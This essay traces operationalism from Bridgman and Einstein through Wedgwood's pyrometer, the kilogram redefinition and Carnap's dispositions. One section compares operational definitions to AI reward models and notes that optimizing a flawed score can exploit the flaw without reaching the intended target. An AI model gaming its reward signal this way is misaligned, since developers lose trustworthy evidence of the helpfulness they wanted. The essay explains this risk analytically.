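# Operationalism in Physics and Psychology, and Defining AI Objectives by Measurement

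## Defining a concept by how it is measured

Operationalism is the view that a scientific concept means nothing more than the procedure people use to measure it. On this view, "length" is shorthand for what someone does with a ruler, and a question about length that no procedure could answer is meaningless. The American physicist Percy Williams Bridgman (1882–1961) gave the view its best-known statement in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). Many physicists welcomed the book, and psychologists, who usually call the doctrine operationism, drew on it to reform their own methods. Philosophers had mostly turned against the doctrine by the middle of the twentieth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009).

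Here, an operation is a specified procedure that yields a measurement, such as laying a ruler end to end along a table. An operational definition states the procedure people use to measure or apply a concept.

### Bridgman's thesis

Bridgman wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations", and he called the concept and its operations "synonymous". In his example, a surveyor measures the length of a house lot by laying a rod with one end at the edge of the lot, marking where the other end falls, sliding the rod forward in a straight line until its first end sits on the mark, and repeating. The length is the number of times the rod fits. A full description would also fix the rod's temperature and rule out magnetic and electrical forces on it. Specifying all these operations fully defines length. A different set of operations gives a different concept, which strictly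 should have its own name.

Bridgman rejected the older habit of defining concepts by their properties. Isaac Newton, for example, had described absolute time as flowing "equably without regard to anything external". Bridgman objected that nothing guarantees that a thing with those properties exists. Every method physicists have for measuring time is relative, so no operation corresponds to absolute time. He concluded that the phrase "absolute time" is meaningless, which is a stronger claim than that absolute time does not exist.

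Bridgman applied the same test to questions. If no measurement could settle a question, he set it aside as a pseudo-problem. Kemble and Birch's memoir *Percy Williams Bridgman* (1970) gives two of his examples: whether a star is at absolute rest, and whether a traveller who took the left fork in a road could have taken the right.

Bridgman allowed mental operations as well as those involving instruments, and he held that mental operations define mathematical concepts such as continuity. But he insisted that a physical concept is undefined outside the range of actual experiment. A statement about untested conditions is an extrapolation, and only later experiments can justify it. This restriction was supposed to ensure that no later discovery could show that a definition presupposed something false, since the definition would mention only what experimenters had done.

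### Measuring pressures nobody had reached

Bridgman received the Nobel Prize in 1946 for his work on the behaviour of materials under very high pressure. According to *Bridgman, Percy Williams* (Kemble, Birch and Holton, 1970), he had to devise and calibrate his own pressure instruments for work above about 3,000 atmospheres. By 1910 he was reporting pressures of 20,000 kilograms per square centimetre, roughly 20,000 times atmospheric pressure at sea level, and he worried in print that so large a figure would make readers distrust all his data.

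Bridgman's solution was a chain of gauges. The chain started from the free-piston gauge, in which a known load balances the fluid's force on a piston of known area, so that force divided by area gives the pressure. For everyday work he preferred a coil of manganin, an alloy whose electrical resistance changes with pressure, because the coil fitted inside a leak-free system. An earlier experimenter, Lisell, had found that manganin's resistance changes linearly with pressure up to 4,200 atmospheres, but Bridgman could not tell from the coil alone whether this held at higher pressures. Kemble and Birch report that in 1911 he compared the coil with a new free-piston gauge and found that the relation stayed linear to at least 12,000 kilograms per square centimetre. He then calibrated later coils at a fixed point, the pressure at which mercury melts at 0 °C, which he put at 7,640 kilograms per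 square centimetre. Experimenters with more elaborate apparatus obtained 7,715.6 in 1963, so his standard may have been about 1 per cent too low.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that all previously known gauges broke down at the extreme pressures Bridgman reached. This describes his problem fairly, although he solved it partly by extending other people's designs. It is harder to establish how far his laboratory work led to his philosophy. Kemble and Birch infer that his notion of the "operational" must have been closely related to his work with pumps and gauges. In his 1927 preface, Bridgman mentions only that he had felt a need throughout his experimental work to understand the foundations of physics better.

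In 1914 Bridgman took over two advanced courses in electrodynamics after a colleague died, and the conceptual confusion he found in them distressed him. Teaching them was also his first serious encounter with special relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of space and time for bodies in uniform motion. Einstein's treatment of the word "simultaneous" became the model case in Bridgman's 1927 book.

### Einstein's procedure for "simultaneous"

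It is easy to judge whether two events happen at the same time when they happen in the same place. Einstein (1905) observed in *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies* that "the train arrives at 7 o'clock" means that the train arrives at the same moment as the hand of a nearby watch points to 7. However, a watch in one town does not by itself give the time of an event in another.

In a popular account, Einstein, in *Relativity*, asked the reader to imagine lightning striking a railway embankment at two distant places, A and B. To say that the strokes were simultaneous, a physicist needs a way of finding out whether they were. Einstein proposed this one:

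1. Measure along the rails from A to B and find the midpoint, M.
2. Station an observer at M with two mirrors set at a right angle, so that both places are visible at once.
3. If the observer sees the two flashes at the same moment, the strokes were simultaneous.

The test looks circular, because it seems to assume that light takes as long to travel from A to M as from B to M, and nobody could check this without clocks at A and B that already agree. Einstein replied that the equal travel times are a stipulation, adopted to give "simultaneous" a definite meaning, and not a hypothesis about light.

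The 1905 paper has a version for setting clocks. A light ray leaves A when the clock there shows t₁, reflects at B when B's clock shows t₂, and returns to A at t₃ on A's clock. The clocks agree, by definition, if

t₂ − t₁ = t₃ − t₂.

If the ray leaves at 0 and returns at 10 microseconds, B's clock must show 5 at the reflection.

Now suppose a rod of length r, as measured from the ground, moves at speed v, with a clock at each end that always shows the ground system's time. Observers riding on the rod run the same light test. If c is the speed of light, the ray takes a time r/(c − v) to reach the front end, which is moving away from it, and r/(c + v) to return to the back end, which is moving toward it. If the rod moves at half the speed of light, the outward trip takes three times as long as the return. The riders therefore find the clocks out of step, while observers on the ground find them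 in step. Both groups have followed the procedure correctly, so whether two distant events are simultaneous depends on the motion of whoever applies the test.

Bridgman took this as proof that simultaneity had never been a property of two events alone, and that physicists could have realized this in advance by asking what they did to judge it. The claim is partly plausible, because asking for the operation exposed a gap in the old concept. But the result about the moving rod also rests on the physical postulates that the laws of nature are the same in all uniformly moving systems and that the speed of light in empty space does not depend on the motion of its source. Bridgman granted that Einstein had gone much further than the conceptual point. The procedure itself also depends on assumptions that Einstein listed as physical hypotheses, including that clocks of identical construction run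 at the same rate, and that if A is simultaneous with B, and B with C, then A is simultaneous with C.

Einstein did not become an operationalist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bridgman complained in 1949 that the general theory of relativity had abandoned the lesson of the special theory, and Einstein answered that a physical theory need not have an operational test for each of its assertions.

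### Two readings of an operational definition

Suppose a clinic defines fever as 38 °C or more on a thermometer under the tongue. On the *strict reading*, the concept is identical with the operation, so the measurement cannot be wrong about who has a fever. A patient who registers 38.5 °C after drinking hot tea has a fever, and a sick patient who registers 36 °C after sucking ice does not. On the *provisional reading*, the operation is a revisable indicator of the temperature inside the body, which it may measure badly. The nurse waits a quarter of an hour and measures again, or uses another thermometer, because the first figure may have been wrong.

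The two interpretations usually lead to the same entries on the chart. They differ only when the instrument's result conflicts with other evidence. Under the strict interpretation, there is then nothing to investigate, because the concept is defined as whatever the instrument measures.

Schlesinger (1967), in *Operationalism*, made a similar point about temperature. A mercury thermometer relies on the theory that bodies expand with heat, and a platinum-wire thermometer on the theory that electrical resistance varies with temperature. Each captures the concept of temperature only in part. Schlesinger reported that this provisional reading had become the general one for physical concepts.

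Psychologists often use the term "operational definition" for both readings. Green (1992), in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, writes that undergraduates learn that nobody can measure anger directly, so the researcher measures loudness of voice or blood pressure and calls that the operational definition. A strict behaviourist might say that anger just is those symptoms. Green thinks most psychologists believe in a real state behind them, and so their "operational definitions" have little in common with the doctrine of the 1920s. An attribute that researchers infer from observations rather than observe directly, such as anger, is called a *construct*. The philosopher Uljana Feest, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, defends the practice by arguing that scientists who offered operational definitions were stating "partially and temporarily" which observations they took as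 signs of the thing they were studying.

### Bridgman's retreat

In 1938 Bridgman conceded that equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". He now thought that to know the meaning of a term he had to know the conditions under which he would use it, and measuring is only one such condition. He also stressed that he had meant "operation" broadly, to include "paper-and-pencil" operations such as calculation. A theoretical concept was acceptable if it was connected to instruments, however indirectly.

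This made the doctrine easier to defend but less informative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces a dilemma posed by the physicist Henry Margenau: if symbolic and mental steps count as instrumental procedures, the requirement is trivial, and if only laboratory procedures count, it is too restrictive. Writers with an interest in the programme also had doubts. In a chapter of the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record*, the behaviourist B. F. Skinner judged that the synonymy claim "cannot be taken literally" and that nobody had found a satisfactory replacement that was equally explicit.

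At a 1953 symposium of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Bridgman said that he had only a historical connection with operationalism and that he had "created a Frankenstein". He said he abhorred the word "operationalism" because it implied a dogma, but he still recommended an attitude of analysing science in terms of what people do.

### From definitions to objectives

People also use measurements as goals. The *target* is what the people setting an objective want to bring about, and a *proxy* is a measurable quantity that they use in its place. To *optimize* a proxy is to look for the available actions that move it furthest in the desired direction. In the clinic, the target is healthy patients and the proxy is the thermometer reading. If the manager pays nurses for low readings, a nurse can earn the bonus by handing out iced water before each round, which lowers the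 readings without curing the infections. This is a *Goodhart effect*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, in which the relation between proxy and target weakens or reverses when someone optimizes the proxy.

Developers of AI systems often set objectives this way. They choose a score and train the system to raise it. Often the score comes from a *reward model*, a second model that developers have trained on human judgements to output it. The developers may want helpful answers, but training raises the score. This resembles an operational definition, because a specified procedure yields a figure that stands in for the concept. Both readings are possible here too. A developer can treat "helpful" as whatever scores well, or treat the score as fallible evidence of helpfulness. The question is what the history of operational definitions shows about such objectives.

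The precedent may not apply to AI objectives, because scientists mostly use measurements to describe, whereas an optimizer uses them to act. Bridgman's mercury standard was perhaps 1 per cent low for half a century, but using it did not increase the error. Training a system to raise a flawed score can widen the gap between score and target, because any action that exploits the flaw also raises the score. The criticism of Bridgman may not apply either. His critics attacked a claim about what words mean, and an engineer can train a system on a number without believing that the number is what "helpful" means.

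## How one concept per procedure fragments length and temperature

Bridgman held that different operations define different concepts, and no single procedure can measure lengths of every size. A rod can measure a field, but nobody can lay one from the Earth to the Moon or across an atom. If Bridgman's rule is right, the word "length" refers to different concepts for fields, orbits and atoms, even though we state all their sizes in metres. Bridgman accepted this consequence, while his critics took it as a reason to reject the rule.

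### Rods, triangles and echoes

A person who measures a table with a rod assumes that the rod keeps its length as it moves from place to place. The method suits objects of roughly human scale that are at rest relative to the rod.

For large pieces of land, surveyors use triangulation. They measure one base line with a tape, then sight a distant point from each end of it with a theodolite, a telescope that measures angles. If the base line has length b and the angles at its ends are A and B, the distance from the first end to the point is

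b sin B / sin(A + B).

With a base line of 100 metres and two angles of 80°, the point is about 288 metres away. The formula assumes that the angles of a triangle add up to 180°, as in Euclid's geometry, and the sightings assume that light travels in straight lines. The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss tested the geometry by measuring all three angles of a large triangle on the Earth's surface, which added up to 180° within experimental error. Bridgman considered this only a partial check, because nobody had laid rods along the sides to confirm the lengths, and any departure from Euclid might grow with the size of the triangle. For the Moon, astronomers in Bridgman's time could measure only two of the angles, from opposite ends of the Earth's diameter.

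A third method times an echo. If a light or radar signal returns after t seconds, the distance is ct/2, where c is the speed of light. An echo from the Moon takes about 2.56 seconds, which puts the Moon about 384,000 kilometres away. Green notes that this method also assumes the signal travels at a constant speed. The method is impractical for remote stars, since an echo from a star 100,000 light years away would take 200,000 years to arrive. Astronomers instead infer the distance of such a star from its brightness and spectral type, using relationships they established on nearer stars. Bridgman concluded that giving the distance of such a star is "an entire different kind of thing" from saying that a goal post is 100 metres away.

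The procedures also change for very small lengths. Physicists calculate that the planes of atoms in a crystal are 3 × 10⁻⁸ centimetres apart by putting X-ray data into an equation from the wave theory of light. For the diameter of an electron, they used the equations of electrodynamics. Bridgman saw this as circular, because testing those equations at that scale would require measuring lengths, which can only be done there by using the equations.

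### Agreement where two methods overlap

Bridgman allowed physicists to keep the same name for a concept when they changed procedures, if the new procedure gave the same numbers as the old one, within experimental error, wherever both could be used. He called this agreement a "practical justification" for keeping the name, but held that the concept had still changed.

Suppose M₁ and M₂ are two procedures, and D is the set of objects that both can measure. They agree on D to within an error ε if

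|M₁(x) − M₂(x)| ≤ ε for every x in D.

We can infer nothing from this about an object outside D, because M₁ gives no result there to compare with M₂. A third procedure, M₃, could give the same results as M₂ inside D and twice those results outside it. M₃ would agree with M₁ on D just as well as M₂ does, so agreement on D cannot show which of the two is the right way to extend the original concept. The same problem arises when someone uses a proxy in conditions where nobody has compared it with the target.

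Bridgman's own example was measuring the length of a moving streetcar. One way is to climb aboard and lay a rod along the floor. Einstein's way is to station observers with synchronized clocks along the track, find the two who are level with the front and back of the car at the same clock time, and measure the distance between them. The two procedures agree when the car is at rest. For a 10-metre car moving at 10 metres per second, special relativity predicts that they differ by less than a ten-thousandth of the width of an atom. At half the speed of light, the rod would still give 10 metres, but Einstein's procedure would give 8.66. The difference was real but too small to detect at the speeds people had tried. Bridgman wanted physicists to remember where they had switched procedures, because later experiments might find a discrepancy at these "joints".

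### What agreement means on the strict reading

In 1928 L. J. Russell objected that the rule makes agreement between procedures insignificant. In Green's account, a thermometer in a patient's mouth and a tape around the patient's chest might both read 37. Nobody would think the match meant anything, because temperature and chest size are different quantities. But on the strict reading of the rule, rod length and triangulated length are also different quantities, so a match between them should mean no more. Nobody should be troubled, either, if the rod and the theodolite gave completely different results for the same field.

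The comparison overstates the problem in one respect. The two 37s coincide for one patient, but the next patient may have a temperature of 38 and a 41-inch chest. Rods and theodolites agree in field after field, and someone who holds the strict reading can record this as a law connecting two concepts, but can't explain the law. Most people would say the two methods agree because both measure the distance across the field, and would expect agreement in the next field for that reason. On the strict reading there is no such common distance, so the only basis for expecting agreement is the record of past matches.

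Russell also argued that the rule could produce many more than two concepts of length, even a separate one for each act of measurement. Measuring with two different rulers involves two sets of operations, and so does measuring with one ruler in two places or on two days.

Bridgman gave a partial answer in 1927. He granted that a full description of measuring with a rod would include the rod's path and acceleration between positions. Physicists leave these out because experience has shown that they do not affect the result, which lets them group many acts into one procedure. But to learn that the path makes no difference, someone must measure twice by different paths and treat the matching numbers as evidence that both acts measured the same thing. Russell complained that the strict reading does not support that inference. If the inference is sound for two paths of a rod, it is hard to see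 why it should be unsound in principle for a rod and a theodolite.

### Whether unity has to be shown

Other critics worried more about the rule's effect on scientific laws. A dropped stone falls a distance of ½gt² in t seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If there are three concepts of length and three of time, this one law becomes nine, and each needs its own experiments. The physicist R. B. Lindsay argued in 1937 that isolating concepts like this would defeat the aim of physics, which is to describe experience with as few concepts as possible. The philosopher Carl Hempel wrote in 1966 that the proliferation would be "practically unmanageable" and "theoretically endless". Both passages appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Hempel added that to keep their laws simple, scientists often have to change the procedure that first defined a concept, and that operationalism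 would prevent this.

Hasok Chang, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, replies on Bridgman's behalf that these critics assume, without proving it, that rods and theodolites measure one quantity, and then complain that operationalism divides it. Bridgman instead presumed that two methods measure two things until someone shows otherwise. He required at least that their results agree where both could be used, and even then he hesitated to conclude that they measured the same thing. He was also less confident than Hempel that nature allows a simple, unified account.

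This is a good reply to the claim that one concept must lie behind all the methods. It is less effective against Hempel's point about laws, since physicists have to try using a unified concept to test whether it works. Bridgman was more flexible in practice than his rule suggests. For constructs such as the stress inside a solid body, he accepted that several operations could correspond to one concept, and even suggested that this is what physicists mean when they call such a thing real. But it is hard to tell whether two methods measure the same quantity or agree by accident, a problem that psychologists later tackled with statistical tests. Lindsay thought that only a theory could settle it. Chang disagrees, and his main example comes from a pottery works.

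### A thermometer made of clay

Eighteenth-century mercury thermometers were useless in a potter's kiln, where mercury boils away and glass melts. Potters described the heat as red, bright red or white, which was too vague to repeat a firing. The English potter Josiah Wedgwood, in *An Attempt to Make a Thermometer for Measuring the Higher Degrees* (1782), first tried a set of clay discs that changed from flesh colour through chocolate to nearly black as the fire grew hotter. He gave this up for general use because people cannot convey exact shades in words. He then turned to the shrinkage of clay, which shrinks in the fire and stays shrunk after it cools.

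His gauge consisted of two brass rules 24 inches long, fixed 0.5 inches apart at one end and 0.3 at the other, and marked off in 240 divisions. An unfired piece of clay just fitted the wide end. After firing, he slid it along until it stuck, and the division where it stopped was its temperature. A piece that had shrunk to w inches wide stopped at 1,200 × (0.5 − w) degrees. Zero was a red heat visible in daylight. On this scale silver melted at 28°, cast iron melted at 130°, and the hottest furnace he had produced reached 160°, enough to shrink a piece by more than a quarter.

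Wedgwood's scale had no connection with Fahrenheit's. He had hoped to link the two through the weight that clay loses below red heat, but the loss was too irregular. He did not need the link to make pottery, because he could record that cream-coloured ware fired at 86° and stoneware at 102° on his scale, and aim for the same figures next time. The Royal Society (2023) reports that he used the instrument in his own manufacturing.

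### The silver bridge to Fahrenheit

Two years later, in *An Attempt to Compare and Connect the Thermometer for Strong Fire*, Wedgwood set out to join the two scales so that all degrees of heat would form "one uniform series". He needed something that responded to heat both below and above the point where mercury fails, and chose the expansion of a piece of silver. He measured the expansion in another tapering gauge, made of a clay that expands very little.

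1. He set the silver gauge to 0 at 50°F. In boiling water, at 212°F, the silver moved 8 divisions. At the boiling point of mercury, which he took to be 600°F, it had moved 27½. Each division was therefore worth about 20°F.
2. He heated the silver together with some clay pieces in a large enamelling oven. When the clay stood at 2¼°, the silver stood at 66 divisions, which gave 66 × 20 + 50 = 1,370°F.
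3. In a hotter fire the clay stood at 6¼° and the silver at 92 divisions, which gave 1,890°F.
4. Four clay degrees thus covered 520°F, so that one covered 130°F, and zero on the clay scale fell at 1,077½°F.

Wedgwood converted a clay reading of W degrees to Fahrenheit with the formula F = 1,077½ + 130W. By this formula, his furnace, which read 160° on the clay scale, was at 21,877°F, more than twice as hot as the surface of the Sun.

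Wedgwood repeated the trials, got nearly the same results, and wrote that he had "little apprehension of any material error". But repetition could only confirm his results over the interval he had measured. He had compared silver with mercury up to 600°F and clay with silver over four clay degrees, and he then applied the result to an interval forty times as long. This extrapolation is the gap in the formal account above, because the overlap did not guarantee that silver kept expanding at the same rate above 600°F, or that clay kept shrinking at the same rate above 6¼°. He looked for an independent check in the ice calorimeter, a new device that measured heat by the amount of ice it melted. Three trials with a clay piece heated in boiling water produced 22 grains of water, then 12, then less than three drops, because the ice absorbed the meltwater and some of it refroze.

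### Daniell's criticism and the later values

The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected that Wedgwood's figures did not fit what people already knew about fires. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he pointed out that silver melts very soon after it reaches a bright red heat, as chemists who had ruined silver crucibles knew. The little extra fuel and draught needed to melt it could not have raised it to more than four times the temperature of red heat. Similarly, he argued, smiths weld iron when its surface begins to melt, yet Wedgwood's figures put the melting of cast iron more than 5,000°F above the lowest welding heat. Wedgwood had noticed the same oddity in 1782 and reported it as a discovery about iron, but Daniell treated it as evidence against the scale.

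The table compares Wedgwood's figures with the current values in NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book of that name.

| | Clay scale | Wedgwood's conversion | Current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red heat visible in daylight | 0° | 1,077°F | 1,036°F |
| Copper melts | 27° | 4,587°F | 1,984°F |
| Silver melts | 28° | 4,717°F | 1,763°F |
| Gold melts | 32° | 5,237°F | 1,948°F |
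| Cast iron melts | 130° | 17,977°F | 2,100–2,190°F |

Both parts of the bridge were faulty. In the second oven trial the silver was still solid at a supposed 1,890°F, although silver melts at 1,763°F, so the silver gauge was already reading too high. The clay was much worse. By current values, one clay degree covers about 28°F between red heat and the melting point of gold, but only about 2°F between the melting points of gold and cast iron, so no single conversion rate could have been right. The scale also put copper and silver in the wrong order, though this may have been one bad reading, since a later experimenter moved silver down to 22°.

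Other people's corrections to the clay scale also had problems. Daniell's *On a New Register-Pyrometer, for Measuring the Expansions of Solids* (1830) describes how the French chemist Guyton de Morveau used the expansion of platinum to reduce the value of a clay degree from 130°F to 62.5°F. Guyton made comparisons only up to the melting point of antimony and assumed a uniform rate above it, which put the melting point of cast iron at about 8,700°F. He also lowered the scale's zero to 517°F. Daniell objected that zero was by definition a visible red heat, and that 517°F is cooler than melting lead, which does not glow. Daniell's own figure for cast iron, from a platinum instrument, was 3,479°F. He found it reassuring that two French chemists had obtained 3,164°F with an ice calorimeter, but both figures are too high by about 1,000°F or more.

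### Heating and melting as links between ranges

Daniell's first argument relied on facts about what fires do, so it did not need a better thermometer. People bring a crucible to white heat by continuing whatever first warmed it, and it cools back to room temperature if they take it out and leave it. A steady fire heats things steadily, and more heat takes more fuel. None of these operations is a measurement, and someone can know how to melt iron without knowing the temperature at which it melts.

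Chang argues that such operations gave temperature a meaning inside the kiln before anyone could measure it there. The operations also gave Wedgwood and his readers practical grounds for believing that the kiln had more of the same thing that a mercury thermometer measures. That is why they wanted a conversion to Fahrenheit, even though the detached clay scale already served the potter. According to the NYU notes, Chang draws from this two requirements for extending a measurement to a new range. The new method should agree with the old one where both work, and it should fit whatever the concept already means in the new range. Guyton's corrected scale failed the second requirement because it put red heat below the melting point of lead, and Wedgwood's converted scale failed it because it implied that silver needed such an enormous fire.

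These everyday links were enough to rule out 4,717°F for the melting of silver, but they were too rough to decide between 1,700°F and 1,900°F. For that, experimenters had to compare instruments, and Chang judges that each of the methods that displaced Wedgwood's was as poorly established as his. Their main advantage was that they agreed with one another. But the two figures for cast iron that reassured Daniell, one from expanding platinum and the other from melting ice, also agreed fairly well, and both were badly wrong.

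Chang presents his account as a defence of operationalism, which he thinks can guide the extension of concepts instead of breaking them up. The defence works only for a looser version of the doctrine. On the strict reading, temperature inside the kiln was whatever the shrinking clay indicated, and Daniell's remarks about fuel and crucibles were irrelevant. Chang himself says that if measurement supplies all of a concept's meaning, we have no reason to expect the meaning to continue where one measuring procedure gives way to another.

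## Why a measurement that defines a concept cannot be wrong

On the strict reading, Daniell could not have shown that Wedgwood was wrong about silver. The philosopher Donald Gillies stated this objection in general form in 1972. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, anyone who accepts the most extreme operationalism has no reason to ask whether a method of measurement is valid, because the method defines the concept and is therefore valid by convention, or even by tautology.

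Words like "better" and "more accurate" then lose their usual sense. Schlesinger credits L. J. Russell with noticing in 1928 that scientists often call one operation better than another, and that they can do so only in relation to something beyond the operations. Most physicists, for example, would call the 1963 figure for the melting pressure of mercury more accurate than Bridgman's. On the strict reading, the two sets of apparatus define two different pressures, so there is no common pressure that either figure could be closer to.

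Someone who holds the strict reading can still criticize a measurement in some ways. They can say that a nurse who takes the thermometer out too soon has not carried out the operation. They can prefer a procedure whose results scatter less, or drop a concept in favour of another that gives simpler laws. But they cannot say that a repeatable procedure, carefully followed, gives the wrong answer. Wedgwood's procedure was repeatable, but its answers for silver and iron were wrong by thousands of degrees.

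The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* lists this "automatic reliability" among the problems that turned philosophers against operationalism. It also describes the realist alternative, in which a measurement estimates a quantity that exists whether or not anyone measures it. Error is then the difference between the measured value and the real one, and newer procedures improve on older ones by reducing it. Gillies's argument requires only that the concept mean more than a single procedure, so that a procedure can fit the concept or fail to fit it. Realists also have to accept some conventions. The physicist Ernst Mach pointed out in 1896 that different thermometer fluids expand at different rates, and he held that there is no fact about which one expands uniformly until people choose a standard.

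In *Conceptual Innovation in the Exact Sciences*, Gillies's own account of temperature starts from a law instead of a procedure. He imagines physicists first proposing that, for many materials, the temperature of a rod or column is proportional to its length. He grants that testing this looks hopeless at first, because temperature and length are both new concepts and measuring length already requires a rudimentary theory of heat. He aims to show that a series of such laws and tests could still lead to a precise measure without circularity. A thermometer developed this way depends on a law that may turn out to be false.

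In psychology, *Validity and Truth* (Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, 2017) defines a test as valid for an attribute if and only if its scores measure that attribute. On the strict reading, every test that defines its own attribute meets this condition. As a result, psychologists in 1945 were debating whether anyone could improve a defining test. They needed a broader notion of an attribute before they could investigate construct validity, the evidence that a score measures the intended construct. Likewise, an AI developer who defines "helpful" as a high score cannot say that the score was the wrong objective.

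### One cylinder for every kilogram

Until 2019, one kilogram was defined as the mass of a particular cylinder of platinum-iridium alloy, so a measurement that gave that cylinder's mass as one kilogram could not be wrong. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) keeps the cylinder, called the international prototype, in a safe near Paris. The makers also produced 40 copies in the same alloy, which countries took as national standards so that their scientists would not have to travel to Paris for every exact weighing.

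When measurement scientists compared the copies with the prototype, the copies appeared to be growing heavier. Nobody really knows why, according to EurekAlert!'s *the International Prototype of the Kilogram*, a caption to a BIPM photograph. *Kilogram celebrates 125th birthday* (2014) reports that the largest deviation at the 1989 check was about 50 micrograms, roughly the mass of a grain of sand a third of a millimetre across.

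A balance shows only the difference in mass between two objects, so it could not show whether the copies had gained mass or the prototype had lost it. But the prototype had a mass of exactly one kilogram by definition, so the copies had to have gained. If the prototype had in fact lost 50 micrograms, the mass in kilograms of everything else in the universe would have risen by 5 parts in 100 million. A 70-kilogram person would have gained 3.5 milligrams without any physical change.

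Metrologists believed that the prototype could change. Stuart Davidson of the UK's National Physical Laboratory, quoted in the same article, said that "all artefacts will change their mass with time". His remark would be false of the prototype if "mass" meant only the result of comparing an object with it. The remark made sense because the cylinder defined only the unit, and people also understand mass through its role in physics, for example as what makes a body hard to accelerate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about length: even if the whole world defined length by a standard metre in Paris, that definition would not come close to covering everything people mean by the word.

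BIPM could correct some errors even under the old definition. During a calibration campaign in 2014, its staff cleaned and washed the prototype, which removed 16.8 micrograms. The definition set the prototype's mass at exactly one kilogram only after the prescribed cleaning and washing, so the prototype could be 16.8 micrograms too heavy beforehand.

The weights that BIPM used from day to day could also be wrong. BIPM's *Calibration campaign in anticipation of the kg* explains that the bureau used the prototype only very rarely, and that from 1992 it maintained the unit on ten working standards whose masses were not perfectly stable. The maintained unit was traceable to the prototype but not identical with its mass. After the new comparison, the International Committee for Weights and Measures, CIPM (2015), had to advise national laboratories on how to manage the resulting corrections. A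 drift of tens of micrograms mattered only for the most exact work, since the committee put the laboratories' uncertainties for calibrating a one-kilogram weight at between 28 and 1,850 micrograms. Still, an error in a working standard could be detected by comparing it with the prototype, while there was no further standard against which a change in the clean prototype would count as an error.

### A constant in place of the cylinder

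Metrologists distinguish the definition of a unit from its *realization*, the procedure by which a laboratory produces a known amount of it. The cylinder that used to define the kilogram served as both. The 2019 definition of the kilogram separates them by fixing the Planck constant, h, at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ kg m²/s. In quantum physics, h relates the energy of light to its frequency. Other definitions fix the metre and the second, so only one size of kilogram gives h this value.

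The definition specifies no object and no procedure. A laboratory can use any method that physics connects to h, and metrologists have developed two very different ones. One is the Kibble balance, formerly the watt balance, which compares weight with electrical power:

1. The operator hangs a mass m from a coil in a magnetic field and adjusts the current I until the magnetic force balances the weight. If B is the strength of the field, L the length of wire in the coil and g the acceleration due to gravity, then mg = BLI.
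2. The operator removes the mass and moves the coil through the same field at speed v. This produces a voltage U = BLv.
3. Combining the two equations eliminates B and L, which are hard to measure, and gives m = UI/(gv).

Laboratories measure the voltage U and the current I with devices that use quantum effects. The product UI is then k f₁ f₂ h, where k is a known number and f₁ and f₂ are frequencies. The mass is therefore k f₁ f₂ h/(gv).

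The other method counts the atoms in a sphere about 94 millimetres across, polished from a crystal of almost pure silicon-28. The atoms are arranged in tiny cubes, with eight atoms to a cube. If V is the volume of the sphere and a the edge of one cube, the number of atoms is 8V/a³, or about 2.15 × 10²⁵ for one kilogram. Separate experiments give the mass of a single silicon atom as a multiple of h. Multiplying this mass by the number of atoms gives the mass of the sphere, after corrections for its surface layer and for flaws in the crystal. BIPM (2015) was preparing for the change by weighing silicon-28 spheres and developing its own balance.

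Suppose the two methods give masses for the same steel weight that differ by more than their uncertainties allow. At least one result is wrong, and neither laboratory can use the definition of the kilogram to prove that the other made the error. Before 2019, the laboratory that held the prototype could do that. Because the methods depend on largely different physics, one on electrical effects and the other on the structure of crystals, a mistake in the theory behind one of them would probably make their results disagree.

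The new system still fixes the value of h by convention, so an experiment that seems to show a different value in these units counts as evidence of a fault in the apparatus. But no laboratory's result is correct by definition any longer. A strict operationalist could object that a definition without an operation leaves "kilogram" with no meaning until someone supplies a theory. That is true, but it is also why the balance and silicon procedures can measure the same unit, whereas under Bridgman's 1927 rule they would define two different kilograms.

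### Objects that nobody has tested

An operational definition also has to cover objects on which nobody has performed the operation. Rudolf Carnap was a leading member of the logical positivists, philosophers who held that a statement has meaning only if it is a tautology or can be verified. In *Testability and Meaning* (1936–37), he studied words for dispositions, such as "fragile" and "soluble". These words describe how a thing reacts under certain conditions, and they look well suited to operational definition.

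Take "soluble in water". Let T(x) mean that someone puts x in water, R(x) that x dissolves, and P(x) that x is soluble. The obvious definition is

P(x) ≡ (T(x) ⊃ R(x)).

The sign ≡ means "if and only if", and ⊃ means "if … then". In standard logic, a statement with ⊃ is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Carnap considered a wooden match that he had completely burnt the day before. Nobody had ever put it in water, and now nobody could. T is therefore false of the match, which makes T ⊃ R true, so the match counts as soluble under the definition. So does every other object that is never put in water. Similarly, if a clinic defined "feverish" in this form, as "registering 38 °C or more if a nurse takes the reading", everyone whose temperature was never taken by a nurse would count as feverish.

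A natural repair is to call a thing soluble when it *would* dissolve if someone put it in water. This is closer to what people mean, but no operation on the burnt match can show whether it would have dissolved. People judge that from what they know about wood, so the operation is no longer the whole meaning of "soluble."

Carnap kept the simple logic and changed the form of the sentence. He introduced the term through what he called a bilateral reduction sentence:

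T(x) ⊃ (P(x) ≡ R(x)).

In words, if someone puts x in water, then x is soluble if and only if it dissolves. The table compares this sentence with the first definition and with another that Carnap considered, which requires an object both to go into water and to dissolve.

| | P ≡ (T ⊃ R) | P ≡ (T and R) | T ⊃ (P ≡ R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In water, dissolves | Soluble | Soluble | Soluble |
| In water, does not dissolve | Not soluble | Not soluble | Not soluble |
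| Never in water | Soluble | Not soluble | Undetermined |

Carnap thought that neither definition matches what scientists intend. They want to leave open whether untested objects are soluble until they know more, rather than declare them all soluble or all insoluble. They would have to revoke a definition to account for new knowledge, but they can keep a reduction sentence and add another.

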